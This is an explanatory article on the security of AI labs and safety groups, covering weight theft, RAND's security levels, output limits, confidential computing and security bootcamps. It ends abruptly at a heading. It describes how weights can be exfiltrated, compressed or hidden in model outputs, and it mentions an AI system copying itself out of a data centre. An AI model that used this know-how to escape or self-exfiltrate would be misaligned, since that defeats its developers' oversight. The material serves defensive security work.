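# Cybersecurity of AI research groups: the threats they face and why AI safety programmes teach security

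## What AI research groups hold, and how security training reached AI safety programmes

Cybersecurity for AI research groups means protecting organisations that build or study AI systems from people who want to steal from them, spy on them or tamper with their work. These organisations vary widely in size and funding. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Independent safety institutes, such as METR and Redwood Research, test models or study how to keep them from causing serious harm, a field called AI safety. Universities have laboratories, research centres and student societies that work on the same questions, usually with a small fraction of the budget.

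Since the end of 2024, several organisations in and around universities have planned or announced intensive security courses for AI safety researchers, and at least one course, AI Security Bootcamp, has gone ahead. Specialists still disagree about which threats to these researchers are most serious. Some worry most about a foreign intelligence service copying a finished model. Others worry more about people taking ideas with them when they leave, or about weak passwords and neglected servers, and some doubt that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

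### What there is to steal or damage

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model outside the developer's filters and monitoring. Stored at two bytes each, 70 billion weights make a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

Algorithmic insights are techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are stored in code and internal documents, but the people who developed them also remember them, so a thief may be able to learn them through conversation without stealing a file.

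Frontier labs also give outside testers access to unreleased models, normally through an account or a key rather than the weights themselves. Someone who steals the key can't copy the model, but can use it before the company has finished its safeguards and find out what it does before the public knows it exists.

Tests for dangerous capabilities produce another kind of secret. Testers try to learn whether a model can help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and their notes may contain the instructions that worked. Biologists are familiar with this problem. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy give the example of a researcher who records a weakness in existing defences against pathogens in order to fix it, but whose notes would also help an attacker who obtained them.

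Credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) are valuable mainly for the access they give, but computing time is valuable in itself. A stranger with the key to a group's cloud account can run programs at the group's expense, even with no interest in its research.

An intruder may also tamper with data instead of stealing it. Someone with access to training data or model weights could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Someone with access to a safety institute's records could make a dangerous model look harmless. The institute would then publish a false result in good faith, which could do more harm than if the intruder had stolen an accurate one.

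The table gives the usual position of each kind of organisation. Individual groups depart from it in both directions.

| Asset | Frontier lab | Independent safety institute | University group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Its own unreleased models | Mostly open-weight models, which anyone may download, and altered versions of them | Mostly open-weight models, and small models that students train |
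| Algorithmic insights | Unpublished training methods and the record of what failed | Test methods, and some things that labs tell it in confidence | Research before publication |
| Unreleased models | Builds them and decides who may use them | Sometimes has access by agreement with a lab | Rarely has access, and then through one project or person |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Full results on its own models | Results on the models of several companies | Results on public models, and new attacks that it has not yet disclosed |
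| Credentials | Staff accounts, and keys to production systems and training clusters | Cloud accounts, and keys that labs issue to testers | University logins, and keys to cloud services and public models |
| Computing time | Very large clusters | Rented machines | A university cluster, donated credit or a few machines of its own |

University groups hold less than the others, but even students have access to some resources. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, lists computing power, research tools and round-the-clock office access among the membership benefits on its *Get Involved* page. It also admits independent researchers and students from other universities who live near Boston and pass its review. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work at Harvard and MIT, promises its research fellows computing power and a workspace shared with the two universities'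 student groups in *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Such openness is normal at a university but would be unusual at a company that guards trade secrets.

University groups and AI companies also share people. MIT AI Alignment says its members have gone on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the US government's AI testing centre. Boaz Barak, who teaches a course on AI safety at Harvard, is also on the technical staff of OpenAI, according to the course's web page, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025). An attacker targeting a company therefore has some reason to take an interest in the university groups around it.

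### Four basic terms

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student in a group of five has an access key to a company's unreleased model and keeps her test results in a shared online folder.

The group's threat model describes what it is protecting, from whom, and how those attackers could reach it. Here the group wants to protect the key and the results from criminals who resell access to AI models, and perhaps from a rival company that would like an early look. Attackers could get in through the student's laptop, the shared folder or the people who have permission to open it. Deciding whom to leave out of the threat model matters as much as deciding whom to include, because adding a foreign intelligence service would force the group to rethink nearly every precaution.

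An attack vector is one route an attacker can take to reach the target. For example, the student might install a browser extension that checks her spelling but also copies whatever she types, including the key.

Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a system without permission. When the extension sends the key to a server abroad, it transmits a few dozen characters almost instantly, and nobody is likely to notice. The 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which gives a defender who watches the traffic some chance to stop the transfer.

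An insider threat is harm done through legitimate access, whether from malice, pressure or carelessness. Suppose a member leaves for a new job and nobody removes his access to the folder of results. He may sell the results, hand them over because someone has threatened his family, or leave them on an old laptop that he gives away.

### How security became AI safety work

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert. The funder supported many organisations working on global catastrophic risks, such as a worldwide engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI, and wanted the expert to help them protect sensitive work. More than a year later, it still had not found anyone. Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, drew on that experience in their 2019 post, which was not an official statement by the funder.

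They argue roughly that as AI systems improve, the leading projects will attract increasingly capable attackers, including states. If the attackers succeed, a careless or malicious group may be the first to deploy a very powerful system, having stolen technology it could not build itself. Theft would also intensify the race between projects, leaving a project with a close rival less time to check that its system behaves as intended. They say only skilled and experienced security teams can prevent this, and that such people are scarce, especially those who also understand catastrophic risks.

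Open Philanthropy could not easily hire a security professional. Senior people in the field repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that the job market favoured candidates. Good ones could choose among posts with large teams, interesting problems and pay in six or seven figures, while Open Philanthropy's job matched no recognised title and would do little for a career in security. The funder also had trouble judging candidates because it knew little about security, and it was wary of giving a stranger a list of its grantees' weak points.

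The two proposed to address the shortage by having people who already care about catastrophic risks learn security. They estimated demand at the time to be about 3 to 15 people, mostly for work on AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would pass 75 if AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much worse.

The failed search shows only that one funder could not fill one unusual post. A frontier lab can offer the pay, the team and the prestige that Open Philanthropy lacked, so the search is weak evidence that frontier labs would run short of security staff. For the labs, Zabel and Muehlhauser argue instead that a person who has thought for years about the dangers of AI would do the job better than an equally skilled colleague who hasn't. Such a person, they suggest, might concentrate more on state-backed attackers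 and could press a lab to take accidents seriously as well as theft. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and they have no data on how either kind of security staff performs.

They expected the training to be "very challenging", could not say how many of those who tried would succeed, and did not estimate how many years it would take. Nobody at this stage was proposing a four-week course, and their best guess was that people should learn on the job, in a top industrial team such as Google's or in a signals intelligence agency such as the American NSA or the British GCHQ. They would recommend the switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within the next couple of years. One reader replied that the post had led him to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

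By 2022 supporters of the idea could cite recent breaches as well as a funder's trouble with hiring. In 2020 a few young hackers had tricked Twitter employees into giving up their credentials and taken over accounts including those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Early in 2022 Lapsus$, a group with teenagers among its members, broke into NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. A state could presumably do much more than these groups did.

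By then, the case that people in AI security and AI governance were making differed from the 2019 one in a few respects, including its emphasis on complexity. An AI system depends on the laptops of dozens of developers, rented cloud machines, an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code and a long chain of suppliers, and an attacker could get in through any of these. A lab that waits until its models are dangerous would have to secure all of this at once and late, so they argued that the work should start early. They thought it difficult but quite possible to keep ordinary criminals out of an AI lab. They were unsure whether any lab could keep out the best-resourced states, and thought somebody would have to try in order to find out.

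They also included AI policy researchers, who might become targets if a government believed they knew a lab's plans. These researchers could start with easy steps, such as keeping software up to date, encrypting messages and using strong login protection. Finally, they hoped that AI safety researchers would learn the security professional's habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, which the 2019 post had mentioned only briefly. This habit could help even a researcher who never defends a network, though its advocates conceded that it is hard to learn and harder to teach.

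Critics at the time reasonably asked what there was to steal, since labs published most of their methods and outsiders soon rebuilt the rest. Supporters answered that labs were already publishing less and would publish even less as their models grew more capable. Their case therefore depended on forecasts about both secrecy and attackers.

The advice then moved from a forum post into mainstream career guidance, at least by this community's standards. In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, made the field one of its main recommendations, for readers who had some technical knack and would enjoy the work. The article referred them to the 2019 post. Readers who took the advice still had to find their own way into the profession.

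### Who runs the courses

Open Philanthropy, the funder that had failed to hire, also funded group training. According to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024), it recommended $42,807 in December 2024 for a multi-week cybersecurity bootcamp for students interested in AI safety. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups* describes a separate grant of $1,170,000 to the same nonprofit for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT student groups. Of the dedicated security courses on record, the bootcamp would have been the most closely connected to a university student group, but the grant shows only that it was planned, and it is unclear whether it ever ran.

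AI Security Bootcamp did run. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* describes the first edition as a free four-week programme for researchers and engineers in London in August 2025. Its creator, Pranav Gade, is a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI company, but the funding was charitable. Good Ventures lists a grant of $223,134 to Conjecture for a four-week AI security bootcamp with twenty participants, or about $11,000 per participant.

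In London the organisers had taught security to people who knew machine learning. For the second edition they sought experienced security professionals, the group Zabel and Muehlhauser had found so hard to attract. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications* offered 10 to 12 places on a seven-day course in April 2026 and promised to bring participants up to speed on AI. The course seems to have attracted some security professionals. The hosts of an *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup* on 23 April, in the middle of the course, announced that the bootcamp's participants would attend, including security staff from Meta, Microsoft and IBM and doctoral researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley.

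AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is a free course of two to six weeks for people who want to move into AI security or use more security knowledge in their current work. Its organisers, Wrena Sproat and Caleb Parikh, require no background in security. The nonprofit Hack Club is their legal and financial sponsor. The AI Security Forum's advisers include the head of security at Anthropic and the director of the centre on AI and security at RAND, an American policy research institute. The course page lists no dates, and people can use it to express interest in a future bootcamp, so it is unclear whether a first group has met.

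The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) has published a free online guide with coding exercises, which students can work through alone without applying to a programme or travelling. The guide covers attacks on AI models themselves, but not the conventional computer security that protects weights and secrets.

The University of Warwick is the clearest case of a university organising its own bootcamp with security in the title. In its call for participants, *AI Security & Safety*, Warwick offered an eight-week programme from 13 July to 4 September 2026 for £3,000, with scholarships for some early-career researchers. It invited academics, engineers, civil servants and researchers from the intelligence services. Five of the eight weeks were for supervised research projects, which makes the programme closer to a summer research school than to a course in defending computers.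 The call alone doesn't establish that the programme went ahead.

Harvard teaches security much more briefly, as part of a regular course. Barak devoted one of his thirteen sessions, on 18 September 2025, to attacks on models and to security, including the protection of weights, with two guest lecturers from Anthropic. The session lasted less than three hours but reached more people than either edition of AI Security Bootcamp had places for, since Harvard's *2025 Fall Individual Report* gives the course's audience as 65.

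Other universities teach AI and security together without any link to AI safety. *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2025) reports the methods and findings of a hands-on programme from Loyola University Chicago for people who work with AI in industry. Florida Atlantic University announced a free week-long course for its undergraduates in August 2026, the *Practical AI for Cybersecurity Bootcamp*. It meets for two hours a day and covers writing prompts and building AI agents as well as securing models.

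Nonprofits, or a company with a charitable grant, run most of the dedicated security bootcamps for people in AI safety, and they recruit students and researchers from universities that do not run such courses. Student groups mostly teach other subjects. MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative hold a machine-learning bootcamp between semesters, where participants learn to build and examine neural networks until they can reproduce published papers. Oxford's student group, OAISI, ran a similar two-week course in the summer of 2025, the *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, in which participants built a small language model and studied its inner workings. Graduates of these courses can train and analyse a model, but they have to learn elsewhere how to store it safely.

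### Three aims of training

People who call for "security training" in AI safety may want different things, and the arguments made in 2019 and 2022 include three of them.

One aim of security training is to give every researcher safer habits. Anyone with an account can lose it to phishing, messages that trick people into giving up a password or running an attacker's program. This training has to reach the whole group, including visiting students and the office manager. It can be short, and it succeeds if fewer break-ins follow.

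Another aim of security training is to give some researchers technical skill. A person who designs safeguards for AI systems, or advises a government on them, needs to judge whether a proposed defence would hold against a capable attacker. The AI Security Forum's organisers list this judgement among the things they hope participants will gain. Learning it takes weeks of practice and would waste most people's time. The measure of success is the quality of the work these researchers do afterwards.

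The third is recruits for security jobs, which is what Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted. The Singapore organisers pursue this openly, and part of their programme covers how to compete for posts at AI labs and in government. A course of this kind succeeds if its graduates take such posts and do them well, and it may need very few graduates to do so. The London and Singapore editions together had places for about thirty people. That is a substantial number compared with the demand Zabel and Muehlhauser expected, which they thought more likely than not to pass 25 specialists by 2029, though they wrote before the AI boom and demand may be far higher now. It is still a tiny share of everyone who holds a key to a model or a cluster. Recruitment can also leave a research group less secure, since a university group could lose the only member who knew how to protect its accounts if she took the London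 course and then joined a frontier lab's security team.

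## The view that model weights must be protected first

People who want to protect weights first point out that this single set of numbers holds the results of all that goes into training a frontier model, including enormous computing power, a great deal of data and years of accumulated engineering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. A thief does need to know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but may be able to work it out from the weights. Running the model also takes computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

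A thief can also get rid of the safeguards. The developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the stolen file. The weights do include the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, but Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security* that whoever holds the weights can remove that safety training.

Finally, a developer cannot undo the theft of a model the way it can change a stolen password, because the model keeps working for whoever has the copy. The stolen model does fall behind newer ones, so a thief who wants to compete with the developer has to use it quickly. But its age does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so when better ones exist.

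RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights takes this view, as does Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on protection against the most capable states. Frontier labs have written a version of it into their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, committing to stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. The RAND report observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand without setting out concrete plans for stopping them, and it was meant to help supply those plans.

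### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and their four co-authors at RAND and the security company Pattern Labs also started with weights partly because a lab has a decent chance of protecting them. Weights are large, and most people who use a model never need to read them. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more of the staff have to know it. Training data often comes from the public web, which the lab doesn't control. The report doesn't establish that weights are worth more than everything else a lab holds, and it doesn't cover the theft of other secrets or the sabotage of models.

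The authors interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included most of them because someone had already used them against a real system. They included a few because experts thought the attack was new but likely, or because several experts said states had carried it out in secret.

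Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion. An attacker may run unauthorised code on a lab's machines, often through a flaw in outdated software. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a media program on an employee's home computer, which had not been updated even though a fix had been available for more than two years. An attacker may also use a real employee's credentials, obtained by sending a phishing message or finding a key in published code. A third method is to undermine the system that controls access, for example by stealing a master key and using it to forge logins. Finally, an attacker may bypass the main defences because a researcher has left a spare copy of the weights on a server that the security team doesn't know about.

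Another category, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine-learning software, which RAND considers less secure than the software most engineers are used to. It also includes two attacks that don't require access to the weights file. In model extraction, attackers work out weights from the answers to a very large number of queries. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way, but some experts thought extraction very easy and others thought it obviously infeasible. In distillation, attackers train their own model on the answers, which copies the original model's ability but not its weights.

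The remaining four categories owe more to espionage:

- **Unusual access to data or networks.** An attacker can read a decryption key from the electrical signals a computer gives off. Researchers have done this from outside the room with equipment costing $3,000.
- **Physical access.** A visitor can leave behind a USB cable with a hidden chip, on sale for $180, that gives him remote control of whatever computer someone plugs it into. At the far end of this category are armed break-ins and military takeover.
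- **Supply-chain attacks.** Someone once slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, software that many researchers use to train models, and it took data from the machines that installed it.
- **Human intelligence.** A foreign service can bribe or threaten an employee, or train an agent to apply for a job.

RAND adds that a recruiter can lie about who he is. He can pose as a campaigner for slower AI progress and look for an employee who already agrees with him. Staff who worry about the dangers of AI are obvious targets for this approach.

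### How likely the attacks are to work

For every vector, the authors estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts proposed scores, saw the draft results and argued about them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores roughly represent the centre of expert opinion. The authors set aside an expert's view only when known cases contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible but attackers of the same class had already carried it out. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with widely available protections, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

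One way to attack a model is to find and exploit an existing flaw in its machine-learning software. According to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of succeeding this way, and the best-resourced state more than an 80% chance.

Neither figure is the chance of stealing a model, which would usually take several steps. An attacker who needed three steps and had an 80% chance at each would complete all three about half the time. But there are many weak attackers. If twenty amateurs each had an independent 10% chance at one step, the chance that at least one of them succeeded at that step would be nearly 90%.

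The case for the most expensive defences depends heavily on the eight of the 38 attack vectors that are likely to be feasible only for states, and the estimates are weakest for attacks of this kind. Experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, and about ordinary digital attacks. They disagreed much more about leading states and about methods such as physical break-ins and spying. The RAND report reasonably argues that known cases are a poor guide here, since several officials told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of top state operations. But this also means that outsiders have no good way to check the scores.

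### Five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives each a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Access limited to relevant staff, access logs, encrypted weights, a second step at login, basic training for new employees |
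| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for login, tests by outside hackers, phishing drills, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tools that stop even authorised staff from copying weights, two-person approval for sensitive code, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
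| SL4 | OC4: leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Physically separate machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamper-proof hardware, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

A layer is independent if the security team expects it to hold even when all the others have failed. RAND recommends more layers against states because a state may have a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker hasn't fixed because it doesn't know about them. An attacker with only two zero-days may be stopped after two layers, but one with fifty probably won't be.

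*Securing AI Model Weights* said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts interviewed for the report doubted that any system could seriously hinder attacks by the most capable states.

Security training is part of the first three levels. New employees learn about passwords at SL1, everyone attends regular sessions at SL2, and at SL3 staff learn to notice when an outsider is trying to recruit them. But the SL3 recommendations also say that labs should rely on software instead of instructions wherever they can. For example, a lab can disable links in emails from outside so that it doesn't depend on every employee remembering not to click them.

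The levels also require large security teams. At SL3 a lab needs at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its headcount if that is larger. At SL4 it needs about 100, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attackers. A single lab at SL4 would employ far more security staff than Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in 2019 for the whole field, though RAND doesn't require those staff to share a concern about catastrophic risks.

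### What has happened since 2024

RAND recommended that labs begin with seven measures:

- gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the software through which people use the weights
- hire outside teams to attack the lab and report what they find
- build several layers of defence
- set up a programme against insider threats
- adopt confidential computing

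None of these was widespread at the time, and RAND considered all of them feasible within a year.

A year later, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. She based the estimate on her dealings with the companies and gave no figures for individual labs. If she was right, most labs in 2025 couldn't reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, and were far from being able to stop a state.

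Supporters of the weights-first view have since concentrated on SL5. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, researchers who wrote the RAND report propose a national sprint to reach it. RAND has also looked beyond weights in a 2026 report on the theft of algorithmic insights. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together lab security staff, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and former officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* put the number of participants at more than 50, and the task force later reported about 100 on its technical side alone.

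In March 2026 the group published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It doesn't expect labs to adopt SL5 now, but wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

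The draft puts the weights in enclaves, small isolated zones that run only approved code, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. This design would be a poor fit for a company that sells answers over the internet, and Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether a lab could serve customers at SL5 at all. The 2026 draft is written mainly for a lab close to automating its own research. Such a lab would get more of its value from using the model internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the outside world.

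Thiergart and colleagues argue for protecting unpublished research and the integrity of the model as well as the weights. They count an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider threat, and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against states. This gives AI safety researchers a reason to care about weight security even if they think foreign espionage is unlikely.

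Thiergart's answer to a common objection shows the same shift. The objection is that if Chinese developers are catching up and publish most of their weights, it is unclear what they would gain by stealing American ones. She replies that near-equal rivals have more reason to sabotage each other, and that a lab disrupted at the wrong moment might never catch up. That is a good reason to build strong defences, but it differs from RAND's, and it makes a model's integrity as important as its secrecy.

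The labs have helped with this work without committing to follow the result. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, and note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The labs also cooperate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its page *AI Security Workstream* describes frontier systems as high-value targets and lists papers on basic security practices (2024) and hostile distillation (2026). The labs' own safety policies go further than this shared advice because they contain commitments, but they are voluntary, and each company can change its own.

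### Fewer copies and fewer people

A lab can't guard copies of its weights that it doesn't know about, so it first has to find them. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved along the way, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. The security team deletes the copies nobody needs and moves the rest to a few central stores. After that, an employee who wants another full copy has to ask several people, including a senior executive.

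Next, the lab changes how its staff use the weights. Most of them need only the model's answers, so they can use a program that accepts and returns text without giving them access to the weights file. For researchers who retrain the model, RAND suggests functions that pass in the signals needed for training and return only the results. Even a tool that reads out one weight at a time is a risk, because an engineer could run it a trillion times and copy the whole model.

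Some people will still need to run their own programs on the weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people do this on a server that releases very little data, and up to 50 in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. Up to 20 people could copy the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about these numbers. Some said that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut access to a few dozen people at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Tighter restrictions would also hinder some safety research. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings, commonly use software that needs full access to the weights, and RAND's report acknowledges that much of this software would break its rules. University groups mostly avoid the problem by working on open-weight models. A safety researcher who wants to examine a closed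 model from the inside would have to work under the lab's restrictions.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much bigger than most of what a lab sends out, so a lab can slow a thief by limiting the speed of its outgoing connection. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second moves this in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice it.

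RAND's proposed limits are much lower than 1 megabit per second. At SL4, the hardware should limit total output across all connections to a small share of the weights' size per year, such as 5%. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years.

A thief doesn't need a full copy, however. RAND's authors warn that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, half of the one byte assumed here, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. They advise labs to plan for a file at least ten times smaller than the real one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which cuts the transfer from months to days. If the same factors applied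 to the 1-terabyte file, the times would be roughly these:

| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 GB per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| Four bits per weight | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| 16 times smaller | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days | 15 months |
| 100 times smaller | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 10 weeks |

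The strict limit therefore still helps against the theft of a heavily compressed copy, but it gives defenders weeks rather than the years they might have counted on. Looser limits give less protection. At SL3, RAND suggests that each approved researcher might take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out the full file, but an attacker who controlled ten accounts could take out the smallest copy in the table within a month. RAND recommended a tenfold margin before Brown and colleagues published, and a hundredfold compression far exceeds it.

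Limiting how much data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. "Securing AI Model Weights" therefore recommends banning phones and USB sticks near the weights at SL4. At SL5, it would allow data out of an isolated network only on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights file. A network limit also doesn't stop distillation, in which a thief trains another model on the original's answers, because the thief receives the same answers as any customer.

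An attacker who has taken over the server that generates a model's responses can also hide the weights in those responses. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and the attacker can use each choice to encode a few bits of the weights. A customer working with the attacker records the responses and decodes them. The text reads normally and the traffic looks legitimate.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) offers a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's output. A model picks words by a known procedure that uses a random number called a seed. If the lab fixes the seed, a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check which words the model should have chosen. Some of the words will be different if the server has hidden data in them. The scheme limits how much an attacker can smuggle out unnoticed, but the limit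 isn't zero, because honest computers running the same model sometimes produce slightly different results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a product of the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, continues this work.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. One possible harm is to labs that want to train one model across several distant data centres, which requires sending large amounts of data between them. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the limit must leave an enclave on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training impossible.

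### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator or intruder who controls the machine can then normally read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read.

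The lab first needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine chip running the right program, and remote attestation provides the proof. In outline, the process goes like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the key never leaves it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program in its sealed area. Changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
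3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to a computer that the lab trusts.
4. That computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of programs the lab has approved.
5. If they match, the lab sends the weights, encrypted so that only the sealed area of that chip can open them.
6. The program decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers.

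An intruder who has taken over the operating system now finds only encrypted data. If he replaces the approved program with one that copies weights, the fingerprint changes and the lab's computer does not send the weights.

Attestation proves which program is running, but the lab still has to make sure the program is safe. If the approved code has a flaw that releases weights, the chip will certify it anyway. An attacker may also combine several permitted operations to get data out, and Thiergart and colleagues note that current systems have no mechanism against this. They discuss allowing only operations that the lab has checked both individually and in combination.

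RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step. In 2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that part of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's ordinary processor, and that commercial suppliers still don't claim to resist physical attacks. A lab therefore can't yet buy a chip that meets SL5, and new security features take years to design. This doesn't show that RAND's one-year estimate was wrong, because Thiergart and colleagues used a stricter standard than the one RAND had in mind for the near term.

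### The record so far

The best-known loss of model weights was a leak rather than a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. By early March someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. RAND describes this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and counts a second possible case. In January 2024 a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

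Both cases support the claim that nobody can recall a leaked model and the advice to limit copies. They are much weaker evidence for the expensive defences. Meta had sent complete copies to outsiders, so a data limit or a sealed chip at Meta would have made no difference once the files had left. The LLaMA leak is also little evidence of how harmful a theft would be, because Meta chose to publish the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, only a few months later.

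As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a frontier lab and stealing the weights of a closed model. In the known intrusions, the attackers took other things. In early 2023, someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

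The lack of a public case might mean that the labs' defences work, that no capable attacker has tried very hard, or that a theft has happened without the public knowing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, or may notice and not disclose the theft. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

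The lack of publicly known model thefts is better evidence about some attackers than others. Criminals would probably try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it, and an activist would publish it, so a theft by either would be likely to come out. The absence of any such case is fair evidence that these attackers have rarely, if ever, succeeded. An intelligence service would have strong reason to use a stolen model secretly, so the public would probably not know about the theft.

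## The view that people and ideas leak before weights do

The intruder who breached an OpenAI forum in 2023 took technical details but, as far as the public knows, no weights. Some security specialists expect many of the losses from AI labs to be of this kind. Staff know a lab's methods from their work and can explain them in conversation, and the lab can't protect a method by securing a single file.

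In July 2026, two years after its report on weights, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the earlier report's method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It covers what a lab that wanted to keep a particular insight from a particular class of attacker would have to do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues don't claim that these insights matter more than weights, or that labs should keep all of them secret.

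### What a stolen method is worth

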